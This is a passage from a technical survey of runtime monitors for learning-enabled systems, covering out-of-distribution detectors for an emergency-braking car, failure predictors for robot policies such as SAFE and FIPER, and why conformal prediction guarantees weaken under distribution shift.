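*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) presents such a detector for a simulated emergency-braking system, extending their 2020 conference paper. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. One network estimates the distance from camera images, taken 20 times per second, and another brakes so that the car stops 1 to 3 m short. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the distance network on 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The setting changes only the images, not the road grip. In one test run the rain rose past 20, the distance error grew to almost 9 m, and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

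A simple score would be the distance between the new image and its ten nearest training images, but computing it took about two seconds per image, 40 times the interval between images. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore trained networks to produce the score, using two methods. The first is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Since it learned from images with little rain, it reproduces heavy rain badly, and the reconstruction error serves as the score. The second, deep support vector data description (SVDD), trains a network to map all normal images close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as the score. They computed the calibration scores from another 2,040 images.

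A single image is a shaky basis for an alarm. In one normal run, the VAE reproduced a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values dropped until the car had passed it. The detectors therefore combine $N$ p-values into one number:

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon.$$

At ε = 0.5, for instance, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. Integrating over ε means engineers don't have to choose a value. Ten p-values of 0.5 give $M$ ≈ 0.2, ten of 0.05 give about 2,100, and ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. Because $M$ can become so large, the detectors use its logarithm. In one SVDD setting, the alarm goes off when the logarithm for the last ten images exceeds 12. The VAE detector reconstructs the same image several times with random variations in the code and computes one p-value per reconstruction. For each image,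 it then adds the logarithm of $M$ to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance, without letting the sum fall below zero.

If the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected value of $M$ would be 1, and its logarithm would exceed 12 in at most one window in about 160,000. But successive video images resemble each other. Cai and Koutsoukos found that the correlation between scores fell below 0.1 only for images more than nine steps apart, so images within a window of ten are still correlated. The VAE's p-values all come from one image. The researchers acknowledge that the p-values are not independent. They chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay under 25 images and fewer than two false alarms, so the low false-alarm counts they measured are partly a result of the search, and no theorem guarantees them. CODiT, a detector for time series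 that Ramneet Kaur and colleagues published in 2022, is designed to bound false alarms. It scores a whole window, obtains several independent p-values for it and combines them with Fisher's method, a classical statistical test.

Of 200 braking runs, 108 stayed within the trained range of rain and 92 went beyond it. The ranges below cover six settings of each detector. The delay starts at the image where the rain passed 20. The "weighted" versions give more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the distance estimate.

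| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 shifted runs | Average delay (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0 to 2 | 0 | 17.6 to 19.8 |
| VAE, weighted | 0 to 1 | 0 | 21.1 to 24.0 |
| SVDD | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12.0 to 17.8 |
| SVDD, weighted | 0 to 2 | 0 | 13.3 to 18.1 |

A delay of 20 images lasts one second, during which a car at the initial speed covers about 27 m of the 100 m available. SVDD also ran much faster, at about 2.4 milliseconds per image. With 20 reconstructions, the VAE took about 65 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

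On real recordings from a Ford test vehicle, the detectors learned from a cloudy motorway drive and then processed a sunny drive through residential streets. They raised no false alarms in 50 normal episodes and missed at most one of 50 shifted episodes, with delays of about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. This was a fairly easy test, since the weather and road type both differed throughout each shifted episode.

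Vanderbilt University, where Cai and Koutsoukos worked, lists several related "assurance monitors". One identifies which image feature likely caused the shift, so that the system can choose a suitable response. Another uses the monitored network's output as well as its input. A third, for traffic signs, requests a new image from the sensor to improve the classification.

### Unusual but safe

In the cart-and-pole experiment by Lin and colleagues, improbable motions were often safe, so novelty was an unreliable sign of danger. The controller, a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation, and pushes the cart left or right. The safety rule requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps.

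Lin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each setting of gravity, pole length and pole mass, and averaged three quantities: the number of steps within the limits, the robustness value, and the log-likelihood of the trajectory. They computed the likelihood under a probability density estimated from trajectories in the training environment. The likelihood peaked only at the training setting, and in many other settings it fell sharply while the robustness value stayed high. Stronger gravity and a particular range of pole lengths tended to cause failures.

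The bound α on a novelty detector's false alarms covers only cases like the calibration cases, so a detector calibrated without rain can respect a 5% bound and still raise a needless alarm on every rainy run. Cai and Koutsoukos's results contain a similar gap between alarms and crashes. In 105 simulated runs with black lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network, their detectors raised an alarm every time, but the car crashed in only 69.

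Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should predict violations of the safety rule directly. Their experiment supports basing the monitor on the safety rule better than it supports predicting violations. The robustness value agreed with the count of safe steps because both depend on the same two limits, and the researchers computed it from completed trajectories. A real monitor has to forecast the value, with a predictor that may also fail under shift. The cart and pole are also easy to control, so other systems may tolerate less change.

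The best argument for novelty detection is that it needs less information. Lin and colleagues assume a fixed written rule, a known state and an error-free map. The braking car, however, has to estimate its distance to the obstacle with a network that makes errors in heavy rain. A safety monitor that used this estimate could be wrong by up to 9 m, when the intended stopping gap is 1 to 3 m. The VAE and SVDD detectors use the image directly, so they do not need the estimate. Many robot tasks also lack a usable written rule, because it is hard to define something like folding a cloth properly in terms of positions and speeds.

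Weighting the image by its influence on the network's output is a partial compromise. It delayed the VAE detector's alarms by about four images and the SVDD detector's by about one. Cai and Koutsoukos attribute the delay to rain just above the limit, which barely affects the distance estimate. The later alarms then come closer to when the estimate goes wrong.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

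A network can process a novel input correctly, and it can also fail on inputs that look entirely familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) therefore compares three types of monitor on the same task, which is to find the runway in a camera image during landing.

The first type of monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. For landing, it compares the aircraft's position and attitude, from sensors such as GPS, with a permitted landing cone. The aircraft must, for example, be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10 degrees. The check needs no training and is simple enough to verify, but specifying the domain is harder. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images fell inside the cone, and the researchers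 removed the rest before training.

The second type looks for out-of-distribution images by measuring brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than a threshold, such as the 1% quantile of the training images. If each test rejects 1% of normal images, together they can reject up to 4%.

The third type looks for inputs outside the model's scope, meaning inputs the network gets wrong, whether or not they are novel. It records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections and rejects a detection whose values fall outside the recorded regions. Under this classification, many detectors presented as out-of-distribution detectors belong to the third type because they use the network's internal values. An alarm from such a detector could come from an unusual input or from the network's error on an ordinary one.

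Dario and colleagues run the three monitors in series and test them on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and on copies with added brightness, blur, frost, fog or noise at three levels of severity. The corruption leaves the recorded position unchanged, so the first monitor cannot detect it. They judge all three monitors by the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, the share it lets through, and the share of safe images it rejects needlessly. An image is dangerous if the network misses the runway or places it too inaccurately, however normal the image looks. An out-of-distribution detector that rejects many images the network handles well therefore does worse on the third measure.

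### Robots that take instructions in words

Users will routinely give a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements, tasks that it never met in training. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones. Many failures would therefore go undetected without an alarm, but an alarm at every new task would make the robot useless.

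At each step, the SAFE detector takes the vector from the last layer before the model produces a movement, and a network of one or two layers turns this vector into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs of many tasks, labeled only with their final outcomes. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas methods that compare several sampled movements slow the robot down.

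Failure scores often change in the course of a run even when all goes well, so a constant threshold would be too loose at some moments and too strict at others. SAFE uses functional conformal prediction, which calibrates a threshold for each step on successful runs. Engineers split these runs into two groups. From the first they compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $w_t$ at each step $t$. They reduce each run in the second group to a single number, its largest excess over the average in units of the spread:

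$$R = \max_t \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

SAFE sets the alarm threshold at step $t$ to $\mu_t + k\,w_t$, where $\mu_t$ and $w_t$ are the average and spread of the scores of successful runs at that step. The multiplier $k$ is a conformal quantile of each calibration run's largest deviation above the average, measured in units of $w_t$. If $k = 2$, an average of 0.2 with a spread of 0.05 at step 10 gives a threshold of 0.3, and an average of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 at step 100 gives 0.7. A score of 0.4 therefore raises an alarm at step 10 but not at step 100. Because each run contributes only one number to the calibration, the probability that a new successful run sets off an alarm at any point is at most α. SAFE also learns from failures, but its calibration does not use them, so it gives no bound on the rate of missed failures.

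Gu and colleagues trained and calibrated SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. They measured how well its scores separate failures from successes by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one (0.5 is guessing). In four simulated benchmarks, the two versions of SAFE averaged about 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on unseen ones. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, the better version fell from 0.87 to 0.64. In three of five benchmarks, successful runs on unseen tasks set off alarms more often than α allows.

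Such tests are easy to get wrong. In one simulator, successful runs end when the robot finishes the task but failed runs continue to the time limit, so a score that only counted steps would separate the two perfectly. Gu and colleagues removed this difference in length by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest run.

Failed runs can be dangerous or expensive to collect, so several detectors do without them. FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar an observation is. A small network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs, and it copies that output poorly on unfamiliar ones. The second measures the controller's uncertainty about how to move. FIPER samples many possible movements for the same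 observation and computes their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter. Entropy is better suited than variance here, because a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right has a high variance even if both paths are well defined. FIPER sums each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Requiring both cannot raise the false-alarm probability above that of either score alone, so the bound α still holds.

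Römer and colleagues tested this on five tasks, three simulated and two real, with changed objects and starting positions. They compared raising an alarm only when both scores crossed their thresholds with raising one when either did. They also compared functional thresholds with two simpler kinds, a constant threshold and a separate quantile at each step. The per-step quantiles give no guarantee for the whole run.

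| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected (%) | Successful runs with an alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | functional | 72 | 16 |
| both scores are high | constant | 59 | 13 |
| both scores are high | separate for each step | 91 | 35 |
| either score is high | functional | 98 | 82 |
| either score is high | constant | 93 | 57 |
| either score is high | separate for each step | 100 | 95 |

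The figures are averages over settings of α from 0.01 to 0.10. If every successful run had resembled the calibration runs, at most about 5.5% should have set off an alarm under the first two kinds of threshold. The actual rates of 16% and 13% include successes under changed conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. Calibration also used only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, fewer than the 99 needed at α = 0.01. The novelty score was trained on the same runs.

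The thresholds without a guarantee gave the best overall result, detecting 91% of failures, but they raised false alarms in about a third of successful runs. Novelty alone did worse. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, it raised its alarms after only 2% of the run on average, and its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 55%. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type using results on these same tasks, so performance may be worse on a new task. They tested only controllers trained for a single task and leave large vision-language-action models to future work.

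The consistency of the robot's plans is another score that needs no failed runs. Such controllers plan several movements ahead and replan before they have carried them all out, so successive plans overlap. The failure monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* compares the overlapping parts, because erratic changes of plan often precede a failure. It also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. In Römer and colleagues' tests, comparing plans alone gave an average accuracy of 68%, against 78% for FIPER.

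In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for changed scenes by adding such changes to its data. They place distracting objects in the scene, reword the instruction ("grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl"), or do both, and then rerun the robot's model. They add these runs to the ordinary ones used to train the failure score, calibrate the thresholds, or both. The tests used further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting.

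The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over settings of α from 0.1 to 0.9. The first column gives the score of a detector that raises an alarm on every run. π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA are the robot models.

| Test | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
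| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped in every test, but on the real robot with π0 both detectors had F1 scores well below the 0.73 of a permanent alarm. F1 favours a permanent alarm when failures are common, and a score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of these runs failed. Even so, the detectors missed most failures. At α = 0.1, SAFE scored 0.17, which corresponds to detecting roughly one failure in ten, and SAFECAST scored 0.30, or about one in five. The thresholds for this test were based on few successes, 14 from ordinary runs and 9 from changed ones.

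When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled a wider range of visual and language changes in simulation, the detector generally performed worse than it did with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They state that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shift, and that detection may still degrade when a robot encounters a change not represented in the added runs.

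## Why the guarantees fail when the data drift

Every conformal threshold described so far depends on an assumption about where the new score comes from. When that assumption fails, even a correctly calibrated monitor can raise more false alarms than α allows, as SAFE did on unseen tasks.

### The step that needs exchangeability

Take the corridor car's 19 calibration scores again and add the score $R_0$ of a new run. Two of the 20 scores exceed the 18th smallest. This is true of any 20 different numbers, whatever their origin. The bound fails if $R_0$ is one of those two. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, call the scores in this top group "strange". With $K$ calibration runs, their version of the standard proof comes down to one line:

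$$P(R_0 \text{ is strange}) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=0}^{K} P(R_i \text{ is strange}) \le \delta.$$

The inequality holds by counting, because strange scores never make up more than a share δ of the list. The equality needs exchangeability because it replaces the new score's chance of being strange with the average chance over the list, which is correct only if every score has the same chance. Suppose the floor becomes so slippery that each new forecast error is larger than all 19 old ones. Then $R_0$ is always one of the two strange scores, so coverage is zero even though the inequality still holds.

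A milder shift can be worked out exactly. Suppose the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. With many calibration runs, a two-sided 90% interval extends 1.645σ on either side of the forecast. In operation the standard deviation doubles to 2σ, but the interval stays as it was, so it now extends only 0.82 of the new standard deviations. A normal variable falls in that range with probability 0.59. The interval therefore misses 41% of outcomes instead of 10%. Other targets suffer as follows:

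| Target coverage (%) | Coverage if the standard deviation grows by half (%) | Coverage if it doubles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73 | 59 |
| 95 | 81 | 67 |
| 99 | 91 | 80 |
| 99.9 | 97 | 90 |

Stricter targets lose fewer percentage points of coverage, but their miss rates grow by a larger factor. At a 99.9% target, doubling the standard deviation raises the miss rate from one in a thousand to one in ten. More calibration data from the old distribution would not help, because they would only make the estimate of that distribution more precise.

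The monitors in the previous sections mostly use one-sided bounds, which fail in the same way. A one-sided 90% bound covers only 74% of cases after the standard deviation of the errors doubles, and 61% if the spread stays the same but the forecasts become too optimistic by one standard deviation. A novelty detector that flags the most extreme 5% of normally distributed scores would flag 33% of fault-free cases if the spread of the scores doubled.

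Coverage can fall even if the predictor gets no worse. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes two groups of cases, one with small scores and one with large ones, whose proportions differ between calibration and operation. Suppose the corridor car's threshold covers 95% of forecasts on straight stretches and 45% at corners. If nine in ten calibration runs are on straight stretches, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. On a track where half the runs are at corners, it is 70%, although the forecasts are as good as before in each place.

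Coverage can also rise if errors become smaller in operation. The threshold is then too cautious, and the monitor raises needless alarms. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, engineers cannot know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. They tested a standard method with a 90% coverage target on two and a half years of Australian electricity records and measured 85% coverage, which rose to 90% when they shuffled the records into random order.

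### How much coverage a shift can cost

To bound the loss, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcomes. If both distributions have densities, it equals half the area between the two curves. For the normal errors above, the event with the largest difference in probability is "the error is at most 1.36σ". It has probability 0.83 before the standard deviation doubles and 0.50 afterwards, so the distance is about 0.32.

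A shift from $P$ to $Q$ cannot lower the probability of any event by more than the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, and this includes the event that the new score is at most $C$. If all calibration scores come independently from $P$ and the new score comes independently from $Q$, coverage is therefore at least $1-\delta-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses this bound. In the normal example, the bound gives coverage of at least 58%, and the actual coverage is 59%.

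Calibration runs may themselves come from different distributions, for instance when engineers collected them over several months. Barber and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any joint distribution of the scores. They also let engineers give each calibration run a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and they take $C$ from the weighted scores. Let $R$ be the list of all $K+1$ scores and $R^i$ the same list after the new score and the $i$-th old score have changed places. Then

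$$P(R_0 \le C) \ge 1 - \delta - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R, R^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_K}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, the method is ordinary conformal prediction and the loss is at most the average distance. Without exchangeability, the new score and the $i$-th old score may have different chances of being strange, but these chances differ by at most $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R, R^i)$. The bound comes from averaging these differences over the list. If the runs are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so there is no loss for any fixed weights. If the runs are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the new score and the $i$-th old score.

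The bound is useful when the drift is slow. Suppose engineers record one run a day for 1,000 days while a car's tyres wear, and each day moves the distribution of the scores by at most 0.0005 in total variation. With equal weights, the average run is about 500 days old, so the loss is at most about 2 × 0.0005 × 500 = 0.5, and a 90% target guarantees only 40% coverage. If each run instead has 0.98 times the weight of the run after it, Barber and colleagues' formula for steady drift limits the loss to 2 × 0.0005 / (1 − 0.98) = 0.05, so coverage is at least 85%. This weighting also shrinks the effective sample, since the weights add up to about 50 runs. A smaller factor reduces the loss further but soon makes the threshold useless. With δ = 0.1 and a factor of 0.9 or less, the old runs together have too little weight to determine a 90% quantile, and $C$ is infinite.

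The same formula gives no useful guarantee in the first runs after a sudden change, when a monitor matters most. Suppose the car moves overnight to a hallway with shiny walls, where its errors may be entirely different. Every old score can then be at distance 1 from the new one, and the loss can be as large as 1. After $k$ runs in the new hallway, the loss is at most $0.98^k$, which is 82% after 10 runs, 13% after 100 and 5% after 150.

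The bound can also be uninformative because an engineer applies it to the wrong quantity. If three LIDAR rays fail and always return zero, a reading that never occurred in calibration, the distance between the raw sensor data in calibration and in operation is 1. But the forecast errors may hardly have changed, because the monitor in the corridor experiment does not use the LIDAR. Barber and colleagues therefore state their theorem in terms of the scores. The distance between the scores never exceeds the distance between the data they come from, and is often far smaller.

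Even for scores, total variation is hard to estimate. Two samples of measured errors almost never share an exact value, so comparing them directly would give a distance of 1 even if nothing had changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls the estimation impractical without the densities. Engineers can instead estimate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance directly from samples. This is the largest difference, over all values of $x$, between the two distributions' probabilities of a score being at most $x$. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves a coverage bound that uses this distance and is generally tighter than the total variation bound. Suppose the calibration software rounds errors to whole centimetres and the car's software rounds them to millimetres. The total variation distance is then about 0.9, since only one millimetre value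 in ten is a whole centimetre. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 cm, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only about 0.03. In the normal example with doubled standard deviation, however, both distances between the absolute errors are 0.32, because the two densities cross only once.

The bound is also weak for safety because it adds the loss to δ. A shift of 0.01 matters little if δ is 0.1, but if δ is 0.001, it allows a miss rate of 0.011, eleven times the target. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this and derive a multiplicative bound under the stronger assumption that an adversary contaminates only part of the data.

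### How control systems break exchangeability

The successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, even if nothing around the machine changes. Shuffling the steps of a driving log would make the car jump from place to place, so the shuffled order is far less probable than the original. Using one score per run solves this problem because the rank argument then places no condition on what happens inside a run. It also handles changes that occur in every run. If every run, in calibration and in operation, starts in daylight and ends in a tunnel, the change of light is not a distribution shift between runs.

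The remaining condition is that the runs are exchangeable. Zhao and colleagues assume that engineers draw them independently, which is realistic for a simulator that picks its settings from the same distribution at each restart. Ten runs of a real robot on one afternoon share the same light and a draining battery, so the tenth may differ systematically from the first. Machines that rarely stop produce few runs, and a warehouse robot that works for a month without a restart produces only one, with one score. Engineers can cut the month into hours, but each hour begins in the state where the previous one ended.

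Using one score per run does not make the runs exchangeable when the environment changes between them. If the calibration runs come from a simulator and the new run from a real road, swapping the new run with a calibration run changes their joint probability, however carefully the engineers chose their scores. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, divide such changes into abrupt ones, after which the distribution stays constant for a while, and smooth drift, where it moves a little at each step.

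The controller can also cause a shift. Many vehicles use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and plans again. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that the controller's decisions determine which states its predictor has to handle, and that these differ from the states in data collected under another controller. A predictor calibrated on careful human driving may end up running on a car that takes corners much closer to the wall.

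The data can also drift because people react to changes in the system's controller. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a car that keeps no extra distance from them, and 90% of the forecasts are accurate to within 0.5 m. The engineers then make the car keep an extra 0.5 m. Pedestrians notice that the car hangs back and step out earlier, and now 90% of the forecasts are accurate only to within 0.7 m. If the engineers widen the margin to 0.7 m, the pedestrians may change their behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term endogenous distribution shift for a shift caused by changes to the system's own controller.

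Using one score per run does not help when the controller changes, because runs under the old controller are exchangeable with each other but not with runs under the new one. Recalibrating after each change is not enough either. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a threshold calibrated under one control policy is valid only for that policy. The paper extends the guarantee to the next policy by adding an offset to the threshold. To set the offset, engineers must know how far a given policy change can move the scores. Another approach repeats the calibration until the distribution stops changing. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier work on this approach proves convergence under a technical condition, but not coverage after each update.

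A monitor that only observes is less affected by this problem than a planner that uses the threshold to choose its path. The monitor has no influence on the car until its first alarm, so a run that breaks the rule without an alarm would have gone the same way with no monitor on board. Calibration on unmonitored runs therefore still bounds how often such runs occur, provided the threshold covers all steps of a run at once and nothing else has shifted. The bound no longer applies once the fallback controller takes over. When the neural network later regains control, the car may be in a position and at a speed that the network would never have reached on its own.

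### Why no threshold can withstand every shift

Suppose nothing limits how the data may change from one step to the next. At some step, the monitor computes a finite threshold $C$ from past observations and raises no alarm because the predicted robustness value $\hat\rho$ exceeds $C$. The next outcome may come from any distribution, including one in which a violation is almost certain. In a violation, the actual robustness $\rho$ is negative, so the score $\hat\rho - \rho$ is larger than $\hat\rho$ and therefore larger than $C$. Coverage at that step is then close to zero.

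The argument holds for every finite $C$ and any amount of past data, because the change comes after the monitor has set the threshold. The monitor can keep its guarantee only by raising an alarm. Randomizing the alarm helps little, because a 90% guarantee at each step limits the probability of silence to 10%, whatever the monitor observes. A guarantee for every step under arbitrary shift therefore requires an almost permanent alarm, and the few silences carry no information.

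*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves the corresponding result for prediction sets in general. Without assumptions about the shift, no method that produces bounded sets can keep the probability of a miss at or below the target at every step, even if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability.

Under covariate shift, the mix of situations changes, but the outcome in each situation follows the same distribution as before. In the earlier example, corners became more frequent but no harder to predict. If engineers know how much the frequency of each situation has changed, they can reweight the calibration scores and recover the full guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that without this knowledge, no method can guarantee coverage from a finite sample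 with sets of finite size, unless it knows how outcomes depend on the situation.

A guarantee for every possible mix of situations must hold for each situation separately, because the new mix might consist of just one. If the situations vary continuously, the calibration runs almost never contain the exact situation that the car is in, and that situation could behave differently from similar ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that any method with such a guarantee for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every point. Calibrating each kind of situation separately, as the multi-modal monitors do, works only if there are few kinds.

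Physical limits restrict the shift. At its top speed, the corridor car moves 0.24 m between two sensor readings. In the middle of the corridor it is 0.45 m inside the safety limit, so it cannot break the rule at the next step, whatever its sensors or neural network do. This guarantee needs no probabilities. But the monitor predicts five steps ahead, and the car can travel 1.2 m in that time. A monitor that used only the top speed would therefore raise an alarm everywhere in the corridor. Adding a limit on how sharply the car can turn could reduce these alarms.

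Assuming that the data change only occasionally also helps, but Liang and colleagues show that some error remains unavoidable. They consider independent scores whose distribution changes abruptly at most $N$ times in $T$ steps, and add up the gaps at each step between the target coverage and the true probability of coverage given the past data. For any method that sets its threshold from past scores, the worst-case total is at least proportional to $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. Ignoring the constant factor, 3 changes in 10,000 steps give a total of 200, or an average gap of 2 percentage points per step, and 99 changes give an average of 10 points. If $N$ stays fixed, the average gap can shrink as the run gets longer, and their method matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the distribution may change at every step, $N$ grows with $T$ and the average gap need not shrink.

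A valid guarantee therefore requires designers either to assume a limit on the shift or to accept a weaker guarantee. Zhao and colleagues assume a maximum distance between the calibration and operating distributions. The weaker guarantee doesn't hold at each step and controls only the share of misses over many steps. One miss at an unforeseen change then adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the average over 1,000 steps.

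## Monitors that tolerate a limited shift

Engineers can set a threshold that withstands every shift up to a chosen size, though no finite threshold withstands every possible shift. They work out how far a shift of that size could lower coverage and raise the threshold to compensate. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed this method, called robust conformal prediction, in *Robust Validation* (2020), and Zhao and colleagues applied it to STL monitors. The threshold stays fixed in operation, and the guarantee holds for each new run as long as the shift is no larger than the engineers assumed.

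### Raising the quantile

Robust conformal prediction measures the size of a shift by an f-divergence. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the nonconformity scores in calibration and $P$ their distribution in operation. For each possible score, let $r$ be its probability density under $P$ divided by its density under $P_0$, so that $r = 2$ marks a score that is twice as likely in operation. The f-divergence is the average of $f(r)$ over the calibration distribution,

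$$D_f(P\,\|\,P_0) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[f(r)],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. If nothing has changed, $r$ is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The function ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance, $r \log r$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ½(r − 1)² the chi-square divergence.

The engineers assume that the divergence is at most ε and want coverage of at least 1 − δ under every $P$ within that limit. There are infinitely many such distributions, but Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst case depends only on the share β of calibration scores below the threshold. To lower this share to $z$, a shift must make the scores below the threshold rarer by a factor of $z/\beta$ on average, and the scores above it more common by $(1-z)/(1-\beta)$. Because $f$ is convex, the divergence is smallest when the ratio is constant on each side. The lowest coverage that a permitted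 shift can cause is therefore

$$g(\beta) = \min\left\{z \in [0,1] : \beta f\!\left(\tfrac{z}{\beta}\right) + (1-\beta) f\!\left(\tfrac{1-z}{1-\beta}\right) \le \varepsilon\right\}.$$

A simple numerical search finds the smallest β for which $g(\beta)$ is at least 1 − δ. The engineers then use the β-quantile of the calibration scores, slightly adjusted for the finite sample. The shape of the score distribution does not affect β.

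For total variation the condition in the formula reduces to $|z-\beta| \le \varepsilon$, so $g(\beta)$ is β − ε, or zero if that is negative. With a finite sample, coverage at the $p$-th smallest of $K$ calibration scores is at least $p/(K+1)$ before the shift and at least $p/(K+1)-\varepsilon$ after it. It is therefore at least 1 − δ if the engineers set

$$\tilde C = R_{(p)}, \qquad p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

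This $p$-th score exists only if $p \le K$, which requires

$$K \ge \frac{1-\delta+\varepsilon}{\delta-\varepsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon < \delta.$$

If ε is as large as δ, more data do not help, because a shift of that size could make the forecasts arbitrarily bad in a share δ of all runs. The corridor car has only 19 calibration scores, so its monitor stops being useful at a smaller shift. With δ = 0.1 and no shift, the threshold was the 18th score, 0.11 m. With ε = 0.04, $p$ is 19 and the threshold rises to 0.16 m, so the predicted robustness value of 0.14 m causes an alarm. With ε = 0.06, $p$ is 20, which exceeds the number of scores, so the alarm is always on.

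### Which shifts count as small

Under total variation, the condition ε < δ is severe for strict targets, since at δ = 0.01 few real changes would be small enough to satisfy it. The chi-square divergence does not require ε < δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, engineers need the 99.92% quantile and about 1,190 calibration runs, and a shift within this ε can have a total variation distance of up to 0.16.

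The two measures differ in how they treat rare scores. Suppose that errors which made up 0.1% of the calibration scores make up 16% in operation. The total variation distance is then about 0.16, but the chi-square divergence is at least 12.6, because those scores have become 160 times as likely and the divergence squares the change. A chi-square limit of 0.05 therefore holds only if rare large errors stay fairly rare. It also excludes any score that calibration could not produce, since the divergence is then infinite. The divergence is infinite even for normally distributed errors whose standard deviation doubles.

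Total variation ignores how far the scores move, as the example of errors rounded to centimetres and to millimetres showed. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) handles this case with a measure that lets every score move by up to a distance $d$ and a share η of the scores change arbitrarily. The engineers take the quantile at 1 − δ + η and add $d$. With $d = 0$ this is the total variation method. For the rounding example, they would set η to zero and add half a centimetre.

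Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that total variation cannot show how coverage changes at a particular δ. They instead bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On six datasets, their prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case approach, but a coverage gap of about 3% remained.

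### An F-16 with a noisier altitude

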